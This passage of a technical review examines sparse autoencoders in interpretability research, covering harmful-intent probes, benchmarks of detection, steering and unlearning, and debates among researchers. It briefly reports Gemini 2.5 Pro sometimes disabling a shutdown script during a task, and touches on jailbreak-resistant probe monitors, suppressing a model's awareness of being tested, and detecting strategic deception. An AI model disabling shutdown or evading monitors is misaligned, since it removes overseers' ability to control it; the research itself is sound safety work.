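| Harmless tasks built around a prompt | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a numbered list | Repeat it in capitals; give synonyms for its key words |

The harmless tasks keep the alarming text but change the request. Someone who asks how many words a threatening letter contains is not asking for help with a threat, so a probe that reacts only to alarming words will misclassify these prompts. Most of the jailbreaks asked the model to play a role, and one added a string of text designed to break down refusals. Where the jailbreaks differed in strength, the team used the weaker ones for training, which made the out-of-distribution (OOD) test harder.

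The team tried taking the highest value across all of a prompt's tokens, and separately tried using only the value at the token that marks the end of the user's turn. The two methods worked about equally well, perhaps because information about harm collects at that token.

For the single-latent probe, Smith and colleagues used whichever latent worked best on its own. For the others, called k-sparse probes, they selected k latents (between 2 and 50) and fitted a classifier to those latents' values alone. They selected latents either by the difference in average value between harmful and harmless examples or with a regression whose penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the choice of method made little difference.

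The Google DeepMind researchers also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This has little practical use, but it can show whether the SAE has lost information about harm.

The team tried to give SAEs a fair chance. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any replies from the model, so they might have lacked latents for things that come up mainly in chats. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch and also fine-tuned the old ones, and both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount. They then tried resetting some latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones were all already in use, and adding the probes' prompts to the SAEs' training data. Neither made a significant difference. They used the fine-tuned SAEs for the main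 comparison because these were the quickest to produce.

### Results

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. AUROC here is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so it misranked about one in a thousand OOD pairs.

Probes that used a single latent did much worse. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that these probes failed even to fit the training set, but they also report that the best latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the linear probe in some cases. They are also inconsistent about how many latents are enough. They write in the summary that k-sparse probes need about 20 latents to fit the training set, but in the body of the post they write that 5 or more largely close the gap to the linear probe, with a small gap generally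 remaining.

With enough latents, the sparse probes were nearly perfect on in-distribution data but distinctly worse on out-of-distribution data, where the linear probe performed almost as well as before. The team had expected the sparse probes to generalise better than the linear probe. Fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half of the gap between them.

Linear probes on the reconstructions also did worse than linear probes on the original activations. The losses were:

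| SAE | Training | Test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

These numbers are tiny on familiar data and, for the original SAEs, about 27 times larger on OOD data. If they are differences in AUROC, like the main results, a probe on the original SAE's reconstructions ranks about one OOD pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in a thousand for the normal probe. The information the SAEs discarded was hardly needed to classify the training data, but it mattered on new kinds of prompts. Fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of this loss but closed half of the gap for sparse probes, so its main benefit was probably to gather information about harm into fewer latents.

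The linear probe's success surprised the team as well. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast later in 2025 that the model still represented jailbreak prompts as harmful, but the jailbreaks stopped this information from leading to a refusal. A probe can pick up the information earlier in the model. Nanda also said that people would probably be more impressed by the result than they should be, because attackers had not yet had much opportunity to try to break probe-based monitors.

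There is other evidence that such probes can fail. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful in an independent set. A cutoff that worked on one dataset also did not work on another. AUROC does not detect this second problem because it measures only how well a classifier ranks examples, regardless of the cutoff. A group at Google has nevertheless added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

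### Spurious correlations in the data

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its dataset. In an early version of the experiment, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. The team found other differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them. It was not sure it would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless it had read through the data by hand.

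The linear probe also benefited from data that the SAEs had helped to clean, which complicates the comparison. On the uncleaned data, it would presumably have learned some of the same shortcuts and generalised less well. But SAEs weren't the only way to find the shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by running a linear probe over pretraining text and reading the passages to which it responded most strongly.

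The finding was also about the dataset, not Gemma. Smith and colleagues pointed out that someone training a probe on a large model that has no SAEs could therefore check the data first with a smaller model's SAEs. This is useful, but it falls far short of understanding what a model is doing.

### Four possible explanations

Smith and colleagues gave four possible reasons why the prediction had failed:

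- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case sparse probes would struggle even with a perfect SAE. This would be a fundamental problem for SAEs if it means that they cannot isolate the concepts people care about. It might also mean only that harm is a fuzzy notion that depends on the labellers' values, although it would then be surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.
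- Harmful intent may be simple, but the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a blurred form.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so that the probe has to approximate them with the latents it has.
- The SAE may represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones, which would give a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real ones.

The team guessed that the problem had a mixture of these causes. If the latents were blurred or missing, better training might fix it. If the latents were spurious, researchers could delete them by hand, but the team had in effect already done this when it cleaned the data.

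The dense probe did worse on the reconstructions even though it could draw on the contribution of every active latent, which suggests that missing directions were at least part of the problem. Nanda similarly said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the SAE contained several concepts related to harmfulness, but none that was quite what the team was looking for.

### The decision

Smith and colleagues published these results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, and announced that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". By fundamental research they meant work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They planned to keep SAEs as a tool and were especially hopeful about using them to explore mysterious failures in models. They speculated that the field had put somewhat too much effort into SAEs,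 but did not think everyone should stop working on them.

Smith and colleagues found the harmful-intent result disheartening, but wrote that it would not have been enough on its own to make them deprioritise SAEs. Other groups had also reported negative results on detection, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how one group's results became "substantially more negative" on closer study. Most of the successes with a clear baseline comparison involved narrow or contrived tasks, such as recognising a simple text pattern.

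SAEs also had known defects, such as feature absorption, which Nanda later explained with the word "elephant". A dictionary may have one latent for words that start with E and another for "elephant". Because the "elephant" latent already implies that the word starts with E, training can make the activations sparser by switching off the E latent on that word. The E latent then fires on words that start with E, except "elephant" and perhaps ten others.

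No single failure meant much, since nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find convincing cases where they beat the baselines. They took the same view of transcoders and crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that had raised similar hopes. The argument is reasonable as a guide to where a team should spend its time, but it is weaker as evidence about what SAEs can do, because it depends on how well researchers had chosen the tasks, which was soon disputed.

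In the post, the DeepMind team recommended that people still working on SAEs spend less effort on lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity and more on finding out why SAEs failed on practical tasks. It also suggested looking for ways to train them with less compute. If SAEs are a rough tool for exploration rather than a list of the model's true concepts, a small loss in quality may be acceptable in exchange for a large reduction in compute. The team itself turned to comparing different versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It could imagine returning to SAEs if an important and tractable problem came up, or if there were significant progress on their main defects.

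Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had written the announcement post "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field's attention, and that people had often misunderstood him to mean that SAEs did not work. He thought they were a fairly useful tool that had received too much attention.

### Sam Marks's objection

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment did not test what the team said it tested. In a discussion on X, Nanda had said the team tested two of the early hopes for SAEs, that they would represent concepts crisply and that they would decompose the model completely. Nanda still thought SAEs were promising for discovering unknown concepts.

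Marks disagreed. He thought the experiment had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts. He expected that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if SAEs split activations perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing.

A sparse probe can do worse than a dense one even when nothing is wrong with the SAE. Suppose a perfect SAE has a separate latent for each of fifty kinds of harm. A probe limited to ten latents has to leave out the other forty, while a dense probe can use a direction that overlaps a little with all fifty.

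One reader of the post objected that the experiment started from a human definition of harm, which might differ slightly from the model's own concept. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would then do worse on the labels, even though the model's concept is the one interpretability researchers should want to find. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse a request.

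Nanda replied to Marks that this experiment was not the only reason he had changed his mind, and that members of his team disagreed about how much weight it deserved. But he argued that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if the SAE probes had only come close to the linear probe's performance. The large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad.

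Smith and colleagues had already conceded part of Marks's point, writing that in hindsight they were much more confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on out-of-distribution data. The linear probe's near-perfect score also left the SAEs almost no room to do better, which biased the test against them, the opposite of the bias in Templeton and colleagues' steering comparison.

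But Marks's objection does not apply to the reconstruction results. A perfect SAE would have no reconstruction error, so a linear probe would do exactly as well on its reconstructions as on the original activations. The OOD loss of 0.048 is therefore evidence that these SAEs were incomplete. It is weaker evidence about whether the latents they did have were crisp.

Marks also thought the team had drawn too narrow a conclusion. He argued that if an ordinary machine-learning method beats SAEs at a task, people should become less confident that the task needs interpretability at all. He counted a linear probe as an ordinary method when researchers use it only as a classifier and do nothing with the direction it finds. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, agreed with most of this. He said he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general and had moved mostly to other work, but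 he still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them.

Marks considered it a fairer test to let a person read the latents and decide which ones a probe may use. He and his colleagues had done something similar with a classifier that had come to rely on gender. They identified the latents that seemed to represent gender and removed them, without needing labelled data that isolated gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text had since worked well on the same task. This made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, though he still thought the argument for it was sound.

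The two sides moved closer during the discussion. Another member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at unfamiliar data but often divide it in odd ways. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method that learns from labels will probably work better. Marks largely agreed and said he had always treated SAEs this way. He had not realised how many people saw them as a step towards enumerative safety, the plan to list everything in a model, and he accepted that those people had good reason to change their minds.

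They still disagreed about what interpretability is for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to finding unanticipated problems, and he thought Nanda's team attributed nearly all of its value to this. He saw more promise in cases where researchers know what they are worried about but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might tell people what it believes is correct or what they believe is correct. These answers are the same whenever the person and the model agree, so it may be difficult to build a dataset that reliably distinguishes them. One commenter doubted that such cases would come up often if researchers put as much effort into creating the data as they would into interpretability.

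### The December 2025 account

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, is more critical of the team's earlier work. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thought it had made "significant tactical errors". It had judged progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Its new designs reduced that error, but the team did not know how low the error had to be for any particular purpose, or what a lower error would allow researchers to do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk he gave that month, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

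The team now wanted researchers to measure progress with what it called proxy tasks. Researchers would choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI systems, then look for an objective task on current models that tracks progress towards it. If the goal is to uncover hidden aims in future systems, for instance, they can train a model to have a particular hidden aim and ask colleagues who haven't been told the aim to find it. The team advised trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering and probes, and developing complicated ones only when these fail. For open-ended projects, it recommended exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm the findings.

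Google DeepMind illustrated this with an experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to solve a series of mathematics problems, learned that it would be shut down before finishing them, and sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied, so the researchers saw no need to analyse its activations. The team also cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which SAEs did no better than a simple steering vector at suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested.

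Proxy tasks can also mislead people. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The harmful-intent test was a proxy task of this kind, and in March the team found it "unexpectedly hard" to decide how much to conclude from it. By December the team wrote more firmly that the prediction about sparse probes seemed "by and large" to be false, though it noted a study in which SAEs made better detectors of personal information, but not on English text alone. The team's hindsight about 2024 is plausible, but it would have learned less from practical tests than it implies if their results were as hard to interpret as those of the harmful-intent test.

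Nanda concluded in his talk that SAEs are "pretty great" for coming up with hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but that probes and steering vectors work better when they already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team was still interested in SAE research with a practical goal, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

The team had also given up its aim of near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. One reason was that the error left by dictionary learning showed no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error can't be only interference between features. The team did not rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would eventually work, and its members disagreed about how much of the field should pursue it. Critics worried that so much focus on practical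 results would steer researchers away from important discoveries.

### Gemma Scope 2

Later that month the team released its largest set of SAEs so far. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools but hopes other researchers will find them useful. The release covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, with base and chat versions in each of five sizes. Most of the SAEs have about 16,000 or 262,000 latents, and some have a million. The release also includes transcoders for every layer and crosscoders, which work on several layers at once. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

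Several of the changes addressed problems the team had described in March. Each SAE for a base model now has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model. The team also used a version of Matryoshka training, which adds constraints that make feature absorption less common.

Another change dealt with latents that are active on many tokens, often more than 10%, and rarely seem interpretable. The usual interpretability score can hide them because it weights every latent equally. A dictionary could get a high average score from thousands of interpretable latents for particular word pairs, even if a much smaller number of uninterpretable ones did nearly all of the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues therefore recommended also weighting each latent's score by how often the latent is active.

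The ordinary L0 penalty does not prevent such latents, because it depends only on the average number active. Suppose a dictionary has 100 latents and an L0 of 10. Each latent might be active on 10% of tokens, or five might be active on every token and the other 95 on about 5% each. The penalty is the same in both cases. The March post therefore added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, the penalty becomes proportional to

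Σ(pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

where p₀ is the frequency at which the squared term starts to dominate. With p₀ = 0.1, the sum is 20 for the even dictionary and about 63 for the uneven one, so training now favours the even one.

In the March experiments, a frequency penalty removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement. The frequent latents might represent something real that nobody had learned to interpret yet, or the penalty might just split each of them into several rarer latents that were equally hard to understand. Gemma Scope 2 later used a frequency penalty too.

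## Benchmarks of detection, steering and unlearning

The harmful-intent test covered one concept in one model. Other researchers compared SAEs with simpler methods on hundreds of concepts, testing steering and unlearning as well as detection. SAEs did worse than the best baseline each time, although later work on steering narrowed the gap by choosing latents more carefully.

### Probes on 113 datasets

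Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They passed each text through Gemma 2 9B, recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20, and trained probes to predict the answer from it. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

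Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. The baselines were logistic regression on the full activation and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network.

With so many datasets, an SAE probe is bound to beat the baselines on some of them by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one with the best AUROC on validation data. They measured how well the chosen methods did on separate test data, first with only the baselines available and then with SAE probes as well. Adding a method can lower the test score. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and logistic regression scores 0.90, the practitioner will choose the SAE probe, even if their test scores are 0.87 and 0.89.

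With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall for having the option. Kantamneni and colleagues were not surprised, because a dense probe needs little help when it has good data. They expected SAEs to be more useful when data were poor, since a short list of meaningful latents gives a probe fewer ways to go wrong. They tested four such conditions:

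- **Scarce data:** the probes had between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** "yes" examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- **Label noise:** the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Distribution shift:** they trained probes normally and tested them on altered texts, such as translations, for eight of the tasks.

The imaginary practitioner's way of choosing probes works only if the validation data resemble the test data. This is not true under label noise or distribution shift, so for those two conditions the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no average advantage in any of the four conditions. With scarce or imbalanced data, the practitioner chose them on as many as 40 datasets, but this did not improve the results. The best probes came from the SAEs with the highest L0, which are the least sparse,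 even though the method is built around sparsity.

Distribution shift is the condition closest to the harmful-intent test, and here the researchers found out more about what went wrong. One task was to recognise English sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single latent, which a language model had described as responding to mentions of living rooms, did this with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. It was more specific than its description suggested, unlike the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude, which responded to the bridge in several languages.

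Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the SAE probes had relied on spurious latents. For three tasks, they had a language model rank a probe's eight latents by relevance, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on altered texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost on those texts. On the third task, all eight latents seemed necessary. Spurious correlations were therefore probably not the main problem.

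### Early gains and stronger baselines

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. They used each latent's highest value across all of a prompt's tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. This difference in method could have explained the different results, since a concept may appear anywhere in a text.

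When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Anthropic's researchers had included all the tokens in their baseline by taking each activation dimension's highest value across tokens, which works poorly because individual dimensions usually mean little.

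A better baseline learns which tokens to look at. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe with two directions, q and v. The dot product of each token's activation with q determines how much weight that token gets, and the dot product with v determines how strongly it counts towards "yes". The probe's output is the weighted average:

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where w = softmax(x₁ · q, x₂ · q, …)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and the softmax turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. Adding this probe to the baselines reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

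The researchers got a similar result when they used SAEs to look for errors in datasets. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. But ordinary logistic regression flagged many of the same errors. It also reproduced a second SAE finding, that the AI-written texts in another dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

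On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single SAE latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because a classifier with one input can't easily learn the labellers' mistakes. Its overall accuracy was about the same, however, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues also pointed out that an SAE can reveal several patterns in a dataset at once, while a single probe shows only a blend of them. They added that websites such as Neuronpedia make the latents easy to look up.

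The researchers compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Probes built on the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on both concept detection and steering, the use that had made SAEs famous. Its main dataset has 500 concepts taken from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept therefore comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it, which should favour SAEs.

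For detection, a method has to distinguish texts that contain a concept from those that don't. The difference of means, the simple recipe for steering vectors, had an average AUROC of about 0.94 across four layers in two Gemma models. Linear probes did equally well, and asking a language model whether the concept was present gave 0.93. SAE latents chosen by their descriptions averaged only 0.70, but the figure rose to 0.92 when Wu and colleagues chose them using labelled examples. The dictionaries usually contained a latent that could detect the concept fairly well, but it often couldn't be found from its description. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor automatic labels may have held SAEs back.

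For steering, the model has to answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three questions: does it include the concept (C), does it follow the instruction (I), and is it fluent (F)? The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. This matters because strong steering often damages the answer. In a later experiment with the same scoring, a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking. The answer got 2 points for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. A model steered towards China answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept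 but scored zero overall.

The table shows the steering results for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Training on examples, by learning an edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Training on examples, by learning small additions to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
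| ReFT-r1 | A learned direction, used for both detection and steering | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | The latent whose description matches the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE with labels | The latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

SAEs came last, but the difference of means was not much better in layer 31, and no method came close to prompting. The bottom two rows show that using labels to choose the latent, which had greatly improved detection, did not improve steering. A latent that is good for detecting a concept is apparently not always good for steering the model towards it.

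### Input latents and output latents

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguished latents that mainly track what the model has read from latents that mainly affect what it writes next. One latent in Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model began to repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". By contrast, amplifying a latent for "hair" made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

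To measure a latent's effect on the output, they first used its decoder direction to identify 20 tokens it should make more likely. They then gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and amplified the latent to see how likely the highest-ranked of those tokens became. This output score was usually near zero in the first half of the model and higher in the last third. Few latents had both a high output score and a strong connection to the text that activated them.

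Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. SAEs scored 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, two to three times the original figures. In layer 31 they scored higher than ReFT-r1 but lower than LoRA.

Some of this improvement did not come from the new selection method. When Arad and colleagues reran the test without filtering any latents, they got 0.293 and 0.387, well above AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140. They suggested that the scores differed because they had drawn different instructions or because the language model's judgements were unstable. In layer 31, filtering accounts for only about a quarter of the total gain. Filtering also removes the concepts whose latents steer badly, so the higher average doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards one of those concepts. The scores for LoRA and the other baselines cover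 all the concepts.

### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied more directly to AxBench in May with *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. They suspected that the automatic descriptions were at fault, so they replaced them with human-written labels.

The labels came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen used 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a latent was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the latent's topic as detected. They then compared these detections with the users' tags.

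To score each match, they used a variant of F1, a standard measure that combines how many tagged posts a latent finds with how many of its detections are correct. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so it is hard to compare between tags. Their version corrects for this:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), with w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false detections and missed posts. The share of posts with the tag is π, and π₀ is a reference share fixed at 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so one false detection counts as much as ten missed posts. This favours high thresholds, which help to exclude posts that mention a topic only in passing. Users often leave out the tag for such topics.

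Jørgensen and Hansen ignored tags that appeared fewer than 50 times, removed latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They steered Gemma 2 9B with each latent at 20 strengths and used cross-validation to choose each latent's strength. They tuned the procedure on seven of the forums in layer 32 and held out layer 17 as a check.

On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored around 0.6. This was three to four times the original SAE score but still below prompting. The title's claim therefore holds against the difference of means, at least going by AxBench's figures for it, but not against prompting, the simplest baseline.

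Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA was not like for like. They took the LoRA and difference-of-means scores from AxBench instead of running those methods on their own concepts, and they steered in different layers from AxBench. Their tags were also easier targets than AxBench's automatic descriptions. Prompting, which they did rerun, scored higher than it had in AxBench, and LoRA might have too.

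Easier labels can't explain the whole improvement, though. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether answers included the concept, SAEs nearly matched prompting, but a large gap remained with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia descriptions. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so the procedure had found better latents as well as better labels.

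A more serious limitation is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. They started with a dictionary and looked for latents that matched some tag well, whereas AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well a method can steer towards it. Their results show that Gemma Scope contains latents that steer well, but not that a user with a particular concept in mind is likely to find one.

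Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled posts, so it loses one of the main attractions of SAEs, which is that they can be trained without labels. Anyone with posts tagged "baseball" could instead compute a difference of means from them, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not run this natural baseline.

They also attributed the difference from AxBench to steering strength, writing that Wu and colleagues had used one strength for every latent, whereas they themselves had chosen a strength for each. This explanation is doubtful, because Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

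The results also depend on the model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it. They also found cases where the language model judging the answers seemed to make mistakes. In one, a model steered towards cavalry was asked to rewrite "The chicken is ready to eat" less ambiguously and began to write about a hungry horse, but the judge gave it no points for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher scores than the automatic judge on some of the measures, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

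### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering, which would let researchers improve both at once. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability automatically from a sample of its latents, and measured its steering on 100 concepts with AxBench's method.

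The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of about 0.30, where 1 means the rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time.

The connection was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. It weakened as more latents became active, and at an L0 of about 520 it was slightly negative, though not reliably different from zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that sparsity made little difference to steering once they had selected the latents. The findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues' result concerns how well interpretability predicts steering, not how well sparse SAEs steer.

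Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steered best. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Large changes in either direction marked promising latents. The steering scores were:

| Selection method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
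| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues describe their method as 52.52% better than selection by output score. That number is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected latents. The new method's scores are 13% to 41% higher than those from selection by output score. They also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which probably makes the new scores somewhat too high.

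Among these selected latents, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An SAE's interpretability score therefore did little to predict how well its best latents would steer. The scores themselves may be unreliable, a possibility that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines. Wang and colleagues still thought readable descriptions were valuable for other purposes, such as filtering training data.

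Researchers have not settled how to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only those with the highest statistical scores does not give the best results. An SAE may split one concept among several similar latents, so including some that the ranking misses can improve steering.

### Unlearning

Unlearning seemed a natural use for SAEs, since a latent for a dangerous topic might offer a precise way to remove a model's knowledge of it. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this with hazardous biology in two small Gemma models. They counted how many multiple-choice questions the model could no longer answer, and checked for side effects using ordinary web text and questions on unrelated subjects such as geography.

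Farrell and colleagues found that intervening on individual latents could suppress some answers with few side effects, but switching a latent off had no noticeable effect, so stronger interventions were necessary. Intervening on several latents at once removed about as much knowledge as an existing fine-tuning method. It damaged answers on unrelated subjects more, but seemed to damage the model's predictions on web text less. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the way they are used to intervene would have to change a great deal for the approach to succeed.

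Their method also left the model's weights unchanged, so the knowledge was still in them. The method could help a company that runs a model on its own servers, but not one that releases the weights. Later work on the idea includes *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), which reports success with a modified intervention, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

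### When no interpretability method was needed

SAEs lost to several kinds of method, and the losses don't all mean the same thing. Prompting doesn't use a model's activations. Jørgensen and Hansen thought it might be an unfair baseline for steering, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Even so, someone who just wants a model to mention baseball would do better with a prompt. But prompting beat every method that edits activations, so its win is better evidence that the task didn't require interpretability than that SAEs are especially weak.

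The losses to the difference of means and ReFT-r1 are evidence against SAEs in particular, rather than activation steering in general, because those methods also steer by changing activations along a direction but found better directions for the same concepts. The difference between SAEs and these methods matters most where prompting would defeat the purpose, as when Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from detecting that it was being tested.

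The probing results are harder to classify. All the probes used the same activations, so the baselines had no extra information. But Kantamneni and colleagues conceded that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a small advantage. They also used one layer for every task, which may have hurt SAEs. A concept that is clear in one layer may be faint and scattered in another, which hurts a sparse probe more than a dense one.

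These objections do not explain why the living-room latent failed on French, because that failure does not depend on what the latent is compared with. The latent could still be faithful to Gemma if the model represents the English phrase separately, but then the latent's description was wrong.

Ordinary fine-tuning performed best at unlearning, so the task as scored did not require interpretability. It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has removed knowledge or only hidden it, and Farrell and colleagues thought a method people could understand might give more confidence. Their comparison did not measure that benefit, and their own method could not have fully provided it because it left the knowledge in the weights.

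### How independent the results are

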